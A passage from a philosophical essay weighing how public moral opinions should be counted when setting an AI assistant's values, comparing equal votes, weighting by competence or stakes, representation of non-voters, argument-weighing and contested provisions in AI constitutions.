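The main argument for equal votes is political equality. People affected by an assistant's advice disagree about morality and about whose moral judgment is best. A developer who gives some people extra votes has to take a side on whose judgment is best, while equal votes don't require anyone to accept that a stranger's moral judgment is worth more than their own.

Equal votes also keep the people who post the most from outweighing everyone else. Nobody chose the unequal weights in a corpus because they were fair or wise. Few people would argue that a man who posts 90 times deserves 90 votes, so even someone who rejects equal votes in principle could prefer them to the current weights.

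### Extra weight for competence or for stakes

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for people whose education or occupation suggested better judgment, such as university graduates. His argument resembles the jury theorem result that more reliable voters should have more weight. But Mill also held that the educated should never have enough extra votes to outvote everyone else put together.

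It is hard to find a measure of moral competence that people on different sides could accept. Education is a poor substitute, because educated people share interests and habits of thought, and giving them more weight can amplify their common mistakes. Developers may already be giving them more weight by accident, since a filter that selects educational text favours people who write like graduates, without anything like Mill's safeguard.

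Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Suppose seven people would each lose 1 unit of well-being from a change and three would each gain 5. Equal votes would reject the change by seven to three, although its gains total 15 units and its losses 7. Votes weighted in proportion to stakes would pass it. The college-admissions chatbot that rarely mentioned grants for poor students is a case of this kind.

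Ordinary preference labels don't record how much people care. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some simplified models, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to distinguish a population that barely cares from one divided between strong, opposite preferences. But if labellers knew that stronger preferences carried more weight, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

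It is also unclear what counts as a stake in a moral question. A devout person may feel deeply affected by what an assistant tells strangers about lying, but many people would deny that this feeling entitles the person to extra votes. Defenders of equal votes can accept part of the argument for weighting by stakes. They can use fixed rules, such as a ban on hiding information about grants, to protect people with a lot to lose, and leave other matters to an equal vote. Weighting votes by stakes seems most workable where outsiders can verify the stakes, as when disabled people judge whether an answer is accessible.

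### People who cannot write or vote

Interviewers could record the opinions of adults who can't read or have no internet access, so leaving them out is a failure of recruitment. Infants, animals and people not yet born are harder cases, because an assistant's advice about farming or climate policy may affect them but they have no opinions on it to count.

Voters can consider the interests of people who have no vote, and many do. Giving living adults equal votes is a way of choosing who decides, and a person can support it while insisting that voters owe something to everyone affected. This defense of equal votes is weakest where voters benefit from neglecting people without a vote, as they might when burdens fall on people born a century from now. Appointing representatives for those people would help, but someone would have to decide how many votes the representatives get, and couldn't do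 so by counting people, because most of the people concerned don't exist yet.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting opinions

Another objection is that a corpus is a record of arguments, and an argument doesn't become stronger because a thousand people repeat it. On this view, copying and prolific posting matter only if they crowd out other arguments. Insincerity matters less too, since a student in a debate may argue well for a position she doesn't hold. The test of a corpus would be whether it contains the strongest reasons on each side, including those only a few people have thought of.

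Under this view, some practices that would look unfair in a vote make sense. Deleting 5,000 duplicates of an essay removes no arguments. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements for a related reason, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight just because several people had written it down. But this view doesn't support learning moral views from word frequencies, which don't depend on how good people's reasons are.

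The strongest reply is that somebody has to weigh the arguments. If a company or its model decides which ones are good, people with other standards may find that their reasons never count for much. It is also a sign that something may be wrong with an argument when many people have independently considered it and remain unconvinced. People who never write may know things that no published argument mentions, such as what it is like to discover that your family has been lying to you about an illness.

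An AI constitution can keep both the arguments and the count. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a national AI constitution mark some provisions as contested and print minority versions beside the main text, along with who supported each version and on what grounds. A provision would be marked as contested only if people still disagreed after informed discussion, their disagreement was about values rather than facts, and it divided groups rather than scattered individuals. Anyone could see from the record whether the same group was repeatedly in the minority.

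Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the decision-making committee acted in good faith. The result therefore depends heavily on how a country chooses the committee.

### If moral truth depends on human attitudes

If human attitudes determine moral truth, a poll that met all five conditions might settle moral questions, depending on which attitudes determine that truth.

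The view that an act is wrong whenever most people currently disapprove of it has consequences that few people accept. A perfect poll would settle whether any act is wrong, so white lies would stop being wrong if disapproval slipped from 51% to 49% overnight. Anyone who condemned slavery when most people approved of it would have been mistaken by definition.

Many philosophers who connect morality with attitudes therefore appeal to what people would endorse on informed reflection. Suppose 60% of people accept white lies today, but after reflection a third of them would change their minds, as would a tenth of the 40% who now condemn white lies. Support after reflection would then be 44%. Better recruitment and fairer weights would move a count closer to 60%, but on this view the relevant figure is 44%.

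Neither of the public-input trials measured considered judgments. Huang and co-authors recommended more time for deliberation in future work, and OpenAI acknowledged that its participants judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another. Discussion in a citizens' assembly would probably give better evidence, although confident speakers can mislead a group. The consistency checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose can't show whether someone has reflected, because a prejudice can stay stable for life and someone thinking hard about a question may keep changing their answer.

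Some philosophers tie moral reasons to individuals instead of groups. Sharon Street, for example, argues that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values. If so, even a complete record of everyone's considered judgments wouldn't show whether a particular woman should tell her sister that the sweater is lovely. An assistant would have to ask the woman what she cares about.
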